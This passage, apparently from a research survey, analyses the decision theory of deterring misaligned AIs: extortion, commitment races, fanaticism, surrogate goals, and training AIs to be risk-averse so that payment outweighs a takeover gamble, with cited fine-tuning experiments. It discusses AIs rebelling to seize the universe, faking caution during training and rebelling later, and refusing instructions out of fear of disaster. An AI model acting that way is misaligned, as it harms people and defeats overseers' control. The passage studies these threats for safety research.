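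Refusal also discourages other extortionists. If Bob pays Alice, nine more people with buttons may each ask for $1,000, and paying them all would leave him with nothing. Baumann cites the United States' public policy of never paying ransoms to terrorists. Anyone who announces such a policy has another reason to refuse, because giving in would damage their credibility.

But the policy protects Bob only if Alice knows about it and believes it before she commits to the threat. If she has already bound herself to press the button unless he pays, he loses everything by refusing. Baumann sees no obvious solution even if each could read the other's mind perfectly, because Alice might foresee Bob's refusal and give up, or Bob might foresee her commitment and pay. Some threateners also benefit from carrying out a threat, as when a mafia member gains respect by doing so.

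A fanatical agent has a further reason to hesitate over a policy of refusing to pay, because it cannot dismiss the small chance that the policy will fail. Suppose the threatened harm is 10^20 units and each threatener asks for 1,000. If the agent refuses, there is a one-in-a-million chance that somebody threatens it anyway, and a one-in-a-million chance that they then carry out the threat. The expected loss from refusing is 100 million units, whereas paying a single threatener would take only 1,000. But if a reputation for paying attracted 1,000 threateners, each with a 10^−14 chance of causing the harm by mistake after being paid, the expected loss would be just over a billion. The agent should therefore refuse in this case, but only because paying makes the harm more likely overall.

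Two agents can also adopt firm policies that conflict. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo describes agents that rush to make commitments before others do, since whoever commits first can often force the other to adapt. In one of his examples, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies heavily, but they have slightly different ideas of what a fair demand is. When they meet many years later, each considers the other a bully, and neither can back out of the war that follows. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AIs, gives a similar case in its 2026 research agenda, where two AIs, before either can verify what the other has done, each bind a successor to demand 60% of a disputed resource.

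An agent that refuses all threats will ignore deterrent threats too. The deterrer then gains nothing by threatening it and must rely on defences, which work whether or not the agent yields to threats. Defenders would prefer an AI that refuses extortion but still responds to deterrence. Baumann defines extortion as a threat to make someone worse off than they would be by default unless they hand something over, and retaliation as a response to a harmful or uncooperative act. He admits that the default can be hard to identify. An AI that regards its eventual shutdown as aggression might see its own attack as retaliation and the humans' threat to punish it as extortion.

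### Accidents, imitators and the moral objection

A system that can carry out astronomical retaliation may do so when nobody has attacked. Suppose that building one raises the chance of a harm of size 10^12 by 10^−9, because it might malfunction or respond to a false alarm. The expected cost is

10^−9 × 10^12 = 1,000 units

to the agent and to anyone else who shares its disvalue. If the threatened harm is vast suffering, that includes most people. If it is red paperclips, it may include nobody but the agent.

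For people who do share the disvalue, the system has to prevent more expected harm than it causes. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that an attack would do them a billion units of harm and that the risk of accident stays at 10^−9.

| Threatened harm | Expected cost of accidents | Reduction in the chance of attack needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10^12 | 1,000 | 1 in a million |
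| 10^15 | 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10^18 | 1 billion | From certain attack to none |

Adding coin tosses to make retaliation less likely doesn't help much, because a fault could bypass them. So an extremely severe threat with a tiny chance of being carried out poses the most risk from faults relative to the deterrence it provides.

The threat also creates an expected loss if it fails to deter. To offset an expected gain of a billion units, it must carry an expected penalty of about a billion. If the agent attacks anyway, perhaps because it has misjudged the odds, everyone who also disvalues the penalty bears that expected loss on top of the damage from the attack.

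A deterrer that succeeds with a one-in-a-billion threat may also invite imitation, because it shows others that the agent responds to such threats. According to Baumann, extortion works best when the threat harms the target far more than it harms the threatener. The ratio is 20 for Alice's button, and Bob's counterthreat cuts it to 4.4. For an agent that dreads astronomical harm, it could be in the billions. Baumann also considers a "threat auction", in which several extortionists outbid each other with ever larger threats against one target. The target cannot satisfy all of them, so some may carry out their threats. He tentatively thinks such auctions would not work well, because refusing becomes more attractive as the payments add up. This reason is weaker for an agent with unbounded disutility, because the threatened harm can grow faster than the payments.

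Many people would object to the threat on moral grounds even if its expected benefits exceeded its expected harms. Carrying it out would inflict enormous harm, possibly on beings who had no part in the attack, when it was too late to prevent the attack. Baumann thinks people accept proportionate retaliation because most of them benefit from living where it is possible. That reasoning seems unlikely to justify a harm billions of times worse than the attack. A defender could answer that a threat that works harms nobody, but this assumes the system never fires by accident. It also doesn't satisfy people who think it wrong to intend a terrible act even conditionally. The deterrer could bluff instead, but the bluff stops working if the agent finds out.

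### Threats against something harmless

*Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (Baumann 2017) develops an idea of Caspar Oesterheld's for making a carried-out threat harmless. Suppose Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her. She changes her goals so that she also cares strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across exists. Bob can now threaten to make such a sphere unless she gives him money. She may still pay, because she really dreads the sphere, but if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, she survives.

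The change works only if Bob believes it and finds the new threat at least as useful as the old one. Baumann wants the surrogate goal to make threats neither more nor less attractive. If it made them less attractive, threateners might punish Alice for adopting it by targeting her original goal. He would also have her disvalue grow with the size of the sphere, so that a threatener who wanted to raise the stakes would make a bigger sphere instead of threatening her life. But the relative attractiveness of the two threats could change, for example if platinum became cheaper. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides may not know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is.

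Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested the idea on language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on negative advertising, and a surrogate threat to burn the same amount of money. They wanted a model to give in to the surrogate threat as often as it had given in to the ordinary one. Explaining the idea in a prompt worked poorly, but a three-step method did much better. The model first checked for a surrogate threat, then translated it into the ordinary one, and then answered the translation in a fresh context, where it couldn't see that the actual threat was only to burn money. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on examples worked about as well as the three-step method, but it changed the model's behaviour more in unrelated situations where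 money might burn, by about 9% compared with 1–5%.

The models' usual responses were also unpredictable in the preliminary tests. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. One pointless threat was to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. The tests involved only ordinary stakes, so they don't show how a model would treat a tiny chance of an astronomical harm.

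A surrogate goal creates a new problem for a fanatical agent. If the agent's disvalue for spheres has no limit, it may devote itself to eliminating the tiny chance that somebody makes an enormous one for reasons other than a threat. Baumann suggests a dormant goal, which makes the agent mind spheres only when someone creates them to carry out a threat. The agent then has to tell threats from trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult. The agent may also want to drop the surrogate goal, or to protect the spheres with another surrogate goal, so it would have to commit to keeping its new values.

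Miller and colleagues describe a more ambitious trick, in which a paperclip maximiser makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of having as many paperclips as possible.

Baumann suggests that developers could build a surrogate goal into an AI from the start, such as preventing the creation of platinum spheres. Extortionists could still exploit the AI, because it would yield as readily as before, but a deterrer could threaten to make spheres instead of causing suffering. If the AI assigned the spheres a disvalue of 10^12, a 10^−9 risk of the threat being carried out by accident would still be an expected loss of 1,000 units for the AI, while everyone else would risk only the price of the platinum.

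## Agents that are not fanatical

An agent that is not fanatical should be less willing to attack when success is very unlikely, but a remote chance of retaliation may also no longer deter it. Which effect matters more depends on how the agent avoids fanaticism, and every way of avoiding it has drawbacks.

### The cost of avoiding fanaticism

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working, then for one worth 100 years that is another 0.1% less likely to work, and so on. Each trade multiplies the payoff by ten and barely changes the odds. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

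Beckstead and Thomas call someone who accepts every trade reckless, which is very close to fanatical. Someone who refuses one of the trades, however large the payoff, is timid, because they think no gain can make up for a tiny drop in probability. The only other option is to hold that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is no better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

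The CARA agent is timid. If the tickets paid in dollars, starting at $1, an agent with α = 0.01 per dollar would make three trades and stop with a 99.7% chance of $1,000. It would not accept another 0.1% drop in probability even for the whole universe. A resource-linear agent would keep trading as long as the devil could offer a larger prize. But if the prizes were atoms, the devil would be offering every atom in the universe after about 80 trades, when the ticket still had a 92% chance of working. These trades lead to extreme odds only if the agent thinks payoffs can keep growing.

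Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity is harder to accept than it first appears. Suppose a raffle offers a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A second raffle has the same chance of winning, but 99% of wins save 10,000 lives and the other 1% save 999. The second raffle seems clearly better. Each further change multiplies the main prize by ten and saves one fewer person in the rare bad case. After 1,000 changes in total, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid agent that still prefers the first raffle has to reject at least one of these changes, even though each seems to be a clear improvement.

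A timid agent's choices can also depend on things it cannot affect. Independent background risks make no difference to a CARA agent, but a background risk linked to its options can. Suppose the agent will receive $3,000 from elsewhere if a coin lands heads. It would rather have a one-in-two-trillion chance of $3,000, payable only on tails, than a guaranteed extra $3 quadrillion on heads. The second offer is a trillion times as likely to pay and a trillion times as large, but it pays only when the agent already has nearly all the utility it can get.

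Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either treat structurally identical pairs of gambles differently or be absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. They may also have to accept judgments that they know they would reject if they learned more. For example, an agent might prefer a sure gain to a long shot whenever it knows how much value the rest of the universe contains. If it is uncertain enough about that amount, the long shot can give it a better chance of reaching any given total, which is a strong reason to choose it. The agent would then choose the long shot while knowing that it would switch to the sure gain whatever it learned about the rest of the universe. An agent that maximises the expectation of a bounded utility avoids this last problem, because it would still prefer the long shot after learning some of the things it could learn.

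Recklessness has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas argue that it conflicts with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and that it implies any chance of an infinite payoff is better than any certain finite payoff. They do not say which of the three options is right. They add that an agent that is unsure whether to be reckless will end up reckless if it handles that uncertainty by maximising expected utility.

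The same three options exist for losses, but Beckstead and Thomas find timidity even less plausible for losses than for gains, since further years of suffering do not seem to matter less and less. A deterrer would prefer an agent that is timid about gains and reckless about losses, and a CARA agent that can fall below zero is both.

### Small changes to large probabilities

So far, the agent has been choosing between a certainty and a gamble. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) points out that real choices are rarely like this. A voter's candidate usually has a substantial chance of winning, which one more vote raises very slightly. Neither winning nor losing is improbable, but the reason to cast the vote still depends on the tiny probability that it will change the result.

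An attack can also make only a tiny difference to the probability of a prize that is likely either way. For example, an AI might expect a 50% chance of controlling the universe if it waits for a successor with the same goals, and a 50.0000001% chance if it attacks now, so its Δp is one in a billion. Someone who thinks an agent should not attack for a one-in-a-billion chance of the universe should presumably object to this attack too.

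Tarsney argues that nobody can fully satisfy that intuition. A rule that always protected sure gains from tiny shifts in probability would conflict with three very plausible principles: preferences do not run in a circle, a minimal dominance condition holds, and any outcome could be better or worse.

An agent with bounded utility can still give up an ordinary gain for a tiny shift in probability. Suppose its utility runs from 0 to 1, and it expects the future to be either wonderful, with a utility near 1, or terrible, with a utility near 0. An ordinary gain might add only 10^−12 in either case. Moving a probability of one billionth from the terrible future to the wonderful one adds about 10^−9 to expected utility, which is a thousand times as much. The agent would therefore choose the shift, even though it would refuse many simple long shots.

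Tarsney recommends a middle position, in which rational agents can leave some pairs of options unranked. That would not make them easy to deter. If an agent leaves attack and restraint unranked, the two may stay unranked even after a small extra reward is added for restraint, as happened with the agent that could not tell which tail was larger.

### Ignoring improbable outcomes

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends this view, calls it Nicolausian discounting. Nicholas Smith defends a weaker version, in which rational agents may, but need not, ignore such probabilities. Many people seem to ignore them when they run red lights or decline insurance.

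The table compares a fanatical agent with one that ignores any chance below one in a million. The prize is worth 10^15 units, and attacking loses the agent 1,000 units of ordinary value. An agent that doesn't attack has no chance of getting the prize or the penalty.

| Chance of prize | Chance of penalty | Size of penalty | Fanatical agent | Discounting agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−9 | 10^−12 | 10^15 | Attack | Restraint |
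| 10^−9 | 10^−9 | 10^16 | Restraint | Restraint |
| 10^−3 | 10^−9 | 10^22 | Restraint | Attack |
| 10^−3 | 10^−3 | 10^16 | Restraint | Restraint |

Discounting removes the danger in the first row because the agent now ignores the prize. It creates a danger in the third row, where the agent attacks because it counts its one-in-a-thousand chance of winning but ignores the one-in-a-billion chance of retaliation. To deter the agent, a defender has to raise the chance of retaliation above the agent's discounting threshold, which the defender may not know.

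If the agent allows for mistakes in its own model, its estimate of the chance of retaliation may rise above the threshold even if the defender does nothing to raise it. Repeated attempts can also lift the chance of winning the prize above the threshold. A single attack with a one-in-10-million chance of success falls below it, but a plan to make 100 independent attempts has about a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding at least once.

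The simplest form of discounting also has a serious flaw, because any outcome divides into many more specific ones. A 1% chance of retaliation becomes 100,000 separate chances of one in 10 million if the agent distinguishes enough moments when it could happen. Beckstead and Thomas therefore suggest tail discounting, which ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores the most extreme ones at each end, up to a fixed total probability, except to break ties. This solves the problem because splitting an outcome does not change how likely the agent is to do at least that badly.

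Tail discounting still leaves agents open to the attack that raises a 50% chance of the prize by one in a billion. A prize with a 50% chance is too probable to be in the tail that the agent ignores, so the agent gives the increase its full weight. Tarsney credits the philosophers Petra Kosonen and Pietro Cibinel with noticing that tail discounting can be fanatical in ways like this. Cibinel also argues that simple discounting can avoid fanaticism only by allowing circular preferences.

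### Ignoring outlandish outcomes

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek argues that agents should judge far-fetched offers by more than their probability, and compares two cases. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. She offers to hand it over in exchange for some loose change, but only if snow is falling on Los Angeles at daybreak a week from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, but would refuse the man's offer and accept the warlord's.

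Both offers will almost certainly yield nothing, but snow in Los Angeles would fit Kaczmarek's beliefs about the world, while a successful spell would mean abandoning them. Kaczmarek first considers letting agents ignore any outcome that would require a large enough change to their picture of the world. This rule fails when agents are unsure which picture is right. Suppose someone finds two theories of physics equally likely and has built a device in their garage that, when switched on, will destroy the world if one of them is true. Switching it on would plainly be wrong, even though the other theory makes that disaster look absurd.

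Kaczmarek therefore calls an outcome outlandish only if it happens solely in models of the world that the agent hardly believes, and the agent's total credence in those models is tiny. A rational agent may ignore outlandish outcomes but must still consider unlikely events that its best models allow.

Most threats a real defender could make would pass this test. A missile strike on a data centre, a few thousand red paperclips and a box that retaliates if 40 coins all land heads are not outlandish, and the agent would have to count the box at its full one-in-a-trillion chance. Nelson's threat to simulate rogue AIs is less certain to pass. Kaczmarek treats being a brain in a vat as outlandish even if it breaks no law of physics, so an AI could ignore the threat if it thought it was very unlikely to be in a simulation, but not if it thought this was fairly likely.

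The test also limits how far a threatener can raise the stakes. Someone who keeps enlarging a threat will eventually have to claim powers that no ordinary person could have, and the agent may then ignore the claim. It may also ignore prizes that depend on strange physics. But a small chance of conquering the universe by ordinary means remains tempting, so Kaczmarek's agent could still attack at terrible odds if it understood how the attack might work. Kaczmarek leans towards letting agents gamble on the fantastic if they want to, so one agent could perhaps ignore outlandish punishments while another pursued outlandish prizes.

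### A limit on utility

An agent can dislike risk and still be fanatical. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, a cautious agent gives the better outcomes of a gamble less weight than their probability. It might square the probability, so that a one-in-a-million chance of a prize counts as one in a trillion. Beckstead and Thomas note that such an agent is still reckless if its utility has no upper bound. In this example, it will take the gamble if the prize is worth a million times more than an agent using the unsquared probability would require.

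Bounded utility limits how much improbable outcomes can affect expected utility. Let G be the agent's utility in the best possible outcome minus its present utility, and D its present utility minus its utility in the worst possible outcome. An extra chance Δp of a gain then adds at most Δp·G to the expected utility of attacking, and an extra chance Δq of a loss subtracts at most Δq·D.

Suppose G is 1,000, D is one million, and attacking loses the agent one unit of ordinary value. The agent never attacks for less than a 1 in 1,000 extra chance of a prize, however large the prize. If attacking raises its chance of the best outcome by 50 percentage points, then deterring it requires the probability of retaliation to be at least about 1 in 2,000 higher after an attack than after restraint, even if the deterrer can threaten the worst possible outcome. The proposal for risk-averse AIs keeps the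 ceiling but not the floor, at least for AIs that can fall below zero.

### The proposal to pay risk-averse AIs

Forethought recommends training AIs towards CARA so that, if they turn out to have the wrong goals, a modest wage will be worth more to them than a gamble on the universe. Its main example is an AI with α = 0.01 per dollar that has a 50% chance of taking over. Since its utility cannot exceed 1, rebelling is worth at most 0.5 to it. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that humans will pay it x dollars for cooperating, their offer is worth:

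0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x))

This is greater than 0.5 if x is above $393.18, which is where the offer of $394 comes from. More generally, let s be the chance that a rebellion succeeds and m the chance that humans pay. If m is greater than s, the AI cooperates for any amount above

(1/α) × ln(m/(m − s))

The table compares the offers needed for this AI and for a resource-linear one, assuming each has nothing if it fails or if humans do not pay.

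| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that humans pay | Offer to CARA agent | Offer to resource-linear agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 51% | 0.02 cents | 2 millionths of the universe |
| 50% | 51% | $394 | 98% of the universe |
| 50% | 99% | $71 | 51% of the universe |
| 98% | 99% | $460 | 99% of the universe |
| 99% | 98% | No offer is enough | No offer is enough |

The $394 is the present value of all future payments. At a discount rate of 10% a year, it equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. Forethought suggests paying tens or hundreds of times more, in case developers have misjudged the AI's caution or its trust in them, and because AIs' welfare may matter.

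The proposal does not need a precise value of α. If α were one in a million per dollar, the AI would be nearly indifferent to risk over a few thousand dollars, and the offer would rise to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. Forethought thinks a day of superintelligent work would be worth much more than that. But an AI can also be too cautious. With α = 0.1, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394, whereas with α = 0.01 it would cooperate.

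The upper bound on utility matters more than the diminishing value of further resources. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of one plus its wealth also values each further dollar less than the last, but its utility has no upper bound, so for any payment humans offer, a large enough prize would lead it to rebel. It would prefer a 50% chance of anything above about $444 from rebelling to a 51% chance of receiving $394 from humans. If humans offered $1 billion at the same odds, it would still rebel for a prize of just over $1.5 billion.

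Forethought also chose CARA because a sophisticated AI might find reasons to abandon other kinds of caution. Someone who turns down a favourable gamble once may accept it if they expect to face it thousands of times, since the wins and losses tend to even out. Many copies of one AI might all agree to take risks for the same reason. A CARA agent that would turn down each of several independent gambles would also turn down the whole set, so neither argument gives it a reason to accept them. Nobody can exploit its preferences through a series of trades, even though they may look foolish.

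### Very powerful AIs and other objections

The last row of the table shows the proposal's main limit, an AI that is more confident of winning than of being paid. Forethought expects less powerful AIs to come first, including earlier versions of the same AI during training. These would have to consider that an apparent chance to take over might be a test. Developers could pay them to reveal misaligned goals and help make later systems safe. The outcome then depends on whether this help arrives in time and is good enough.

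Some critics doubt that training can give an AI the right preferences. They argue that if developers knew how to give an AI a particular attitude to risk, they would also know how to give it good goals. Forethought replies that risk aversion is an easier target. An AI can have any goal, such as making paperclips, as long as it prefers a high chance of a wage to a lower chance of controlling the universe. Developers can also calculate exactly which gamble a CARA agent should choose, but they may not be able to tell whether an AI has followed a complicated instruction properly.

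An AI that already wanted to control vast resources, and knew it was in training, could still pretend to be cautious and rebel later. Forethought hopes that AIs will learn caution before they are capable of such a plan. It cites an experiment in which fine-tuning on 32 examples made GPT-4o choose safer gambles and describe itself as risk-averse. Such quick learning is encouraging, but it does not show that the caution would last through later training or a real chance to take over.

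Another critic thinks that risk-neutral AIs might be safer for humanity. They would be more likely to attempt a takeover while their chances were still poor, and a failed attempt would warn people and give researchers a misaligned AI to study. Cautious AIs might take the money, or do nothing until a successor was strong enough to win. Defenders of the proposal answer that early attempts might have more than a 1% chance of success, and that people could dismiss a failed one as a malfunction. They would rather give an AI money to spend as it likes and see whether it buys paperclips. The disagreement depends on how convincing a failed attempt would be, which nobody can yet measure.

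A CARA agent's fear of disaster could also make it disobedient. Forethought estimates that an AI with a 50% chance of receiving its pay and using it to soften a disaster would accept instructions that roughly double the risk of disaster. At 90% it would accept a tenfold increase, and it would accept a thousandfold increase only if the chance were above 99.9%. A thousandfold increase could raise the risk from one in a trillion to one in a billion, which most people would still ignore. An AI that gives such tiny chances so much weight might refuse, and developers would lose some useful work.

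### From low stakes to astronomical stakes

Developers cannot train an AI on real chances to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that it behaves the same way when the stakes are enormous. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training language models on hypothetical gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offering them prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. In each of the largest gambles, one option gave a higher chance of a modest payment, representing cooperation, and another gave a lower chance of vast resources, representing rebellion.

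Before training, the model Qwen3-8B chose cooperation in about 2% of these cases. Fine-tuning it on worked examples raised this to about 70%, whether or not some questions had exactly tied options. Training on pairs of good and bad answers raised it to 52%, and directly adjusting the model's internal activations raised it to 39%. The caution carried over to a surprising extent, but even the best versions chose the risky option almost a third of the time.

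Dhoot and colleagues tried a different method in September 2026. They wrote 12 descriptions of a risk-averse character, each naming CARA as the target, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". They put a description in the prompt of a copy of each model, then trained the original model to match that copy on 960 open-ended situations. None of the situations used the test's format, a menu of gambles with stated probabilities. The table shows how often four models then made the CARA agent's choice at astronomical stakes. The last column gives the best result from three of Zhang and colleagues' methods, which did train on that format.

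| Model | Before training | Character training, lowest to highest | Best result from training on gambles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.5% | 37.5–48.5% | 68.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 14.5–32.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.0% | 65.7–88.4% | 63.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5% | 38.0–96.5% | 86.5% |

The 68.5% for Qwen3.5-9B leaves out the answers that the researchers' software could not read, which were more than 5% of the total.

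The method worked far better on the Gemma models than on the Qwen models, although all four models behaved cautiously when the description was in the prompt. The description worked better when it stated what kind of agent the model was than when it gave instructions about what to do. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

The version of Gemma-4-31B with the best result, 96.5%, was too cautious elsewhere. When a separate test offered gambles that a CARA agent should take, it accepted them 61.5% of the time, compared with 82% before training. This was the lowest score of the 12 versions. Some of its apparent success may therefore reflect a general preference for safe-looking options. All four models also became more likely to prefer immediate rewards, which Dhoot and colleagues had not intended.

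The Qwen models looked better when the test format changed. Dhoot and colleagues hid the gamble inside a longer task, asked the model to act through a software tool, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", or let the model divide a budget freely. In these tests, the best versions of the two Qwen models made the right choice 90% and 95% of the time, while the versions trained directly on gambles did so 46–57% of the time. Using only one test format can therefore make a training method look much better or worse than it is.

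Models without such training already show some caution when the stakes are high. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found in November that newer models tend to be closer to risk-neutral on small gambles. In a game, GPT-4.1 valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens at 7.57 tokens, while GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which the researchers count as perfect risk neutrality. But when they raised the average payoff from $10 to $10 million, four leading models became more cautious.

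The largest of these gambles gave even chances of $5 million and $15 million. GPT-5.6 Sol valued it at about 8% less than its average payoff, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 at about 15% less, and Claude Sonnet 5 at 24% less. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 would value it at $5,000,069, or 50% less. An agent whose utility was the logarithm of the payoff would value it at about 13% less, close to the figures for Gemini and Opus. Logarithmic utility has no upper limit, so this much caution does not show that a model would turn down an astronomical prize.

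Mikaelson and colleagues used only gambles with even odds, and the sample questions that Dhoot and colleagues print use probabilities from 1% to 99%. A model could pass these tests by preferring likely payments to less likely but much larger ones, and still treat a one-in-a-billion chance as no CARA agent would. For example, it might ignore a remote risk of disaster, as many people do. Mikaelson and colleagues therefore recommend testing very unlikely, extreme gains and losses, and only the odds in their method would need to change.
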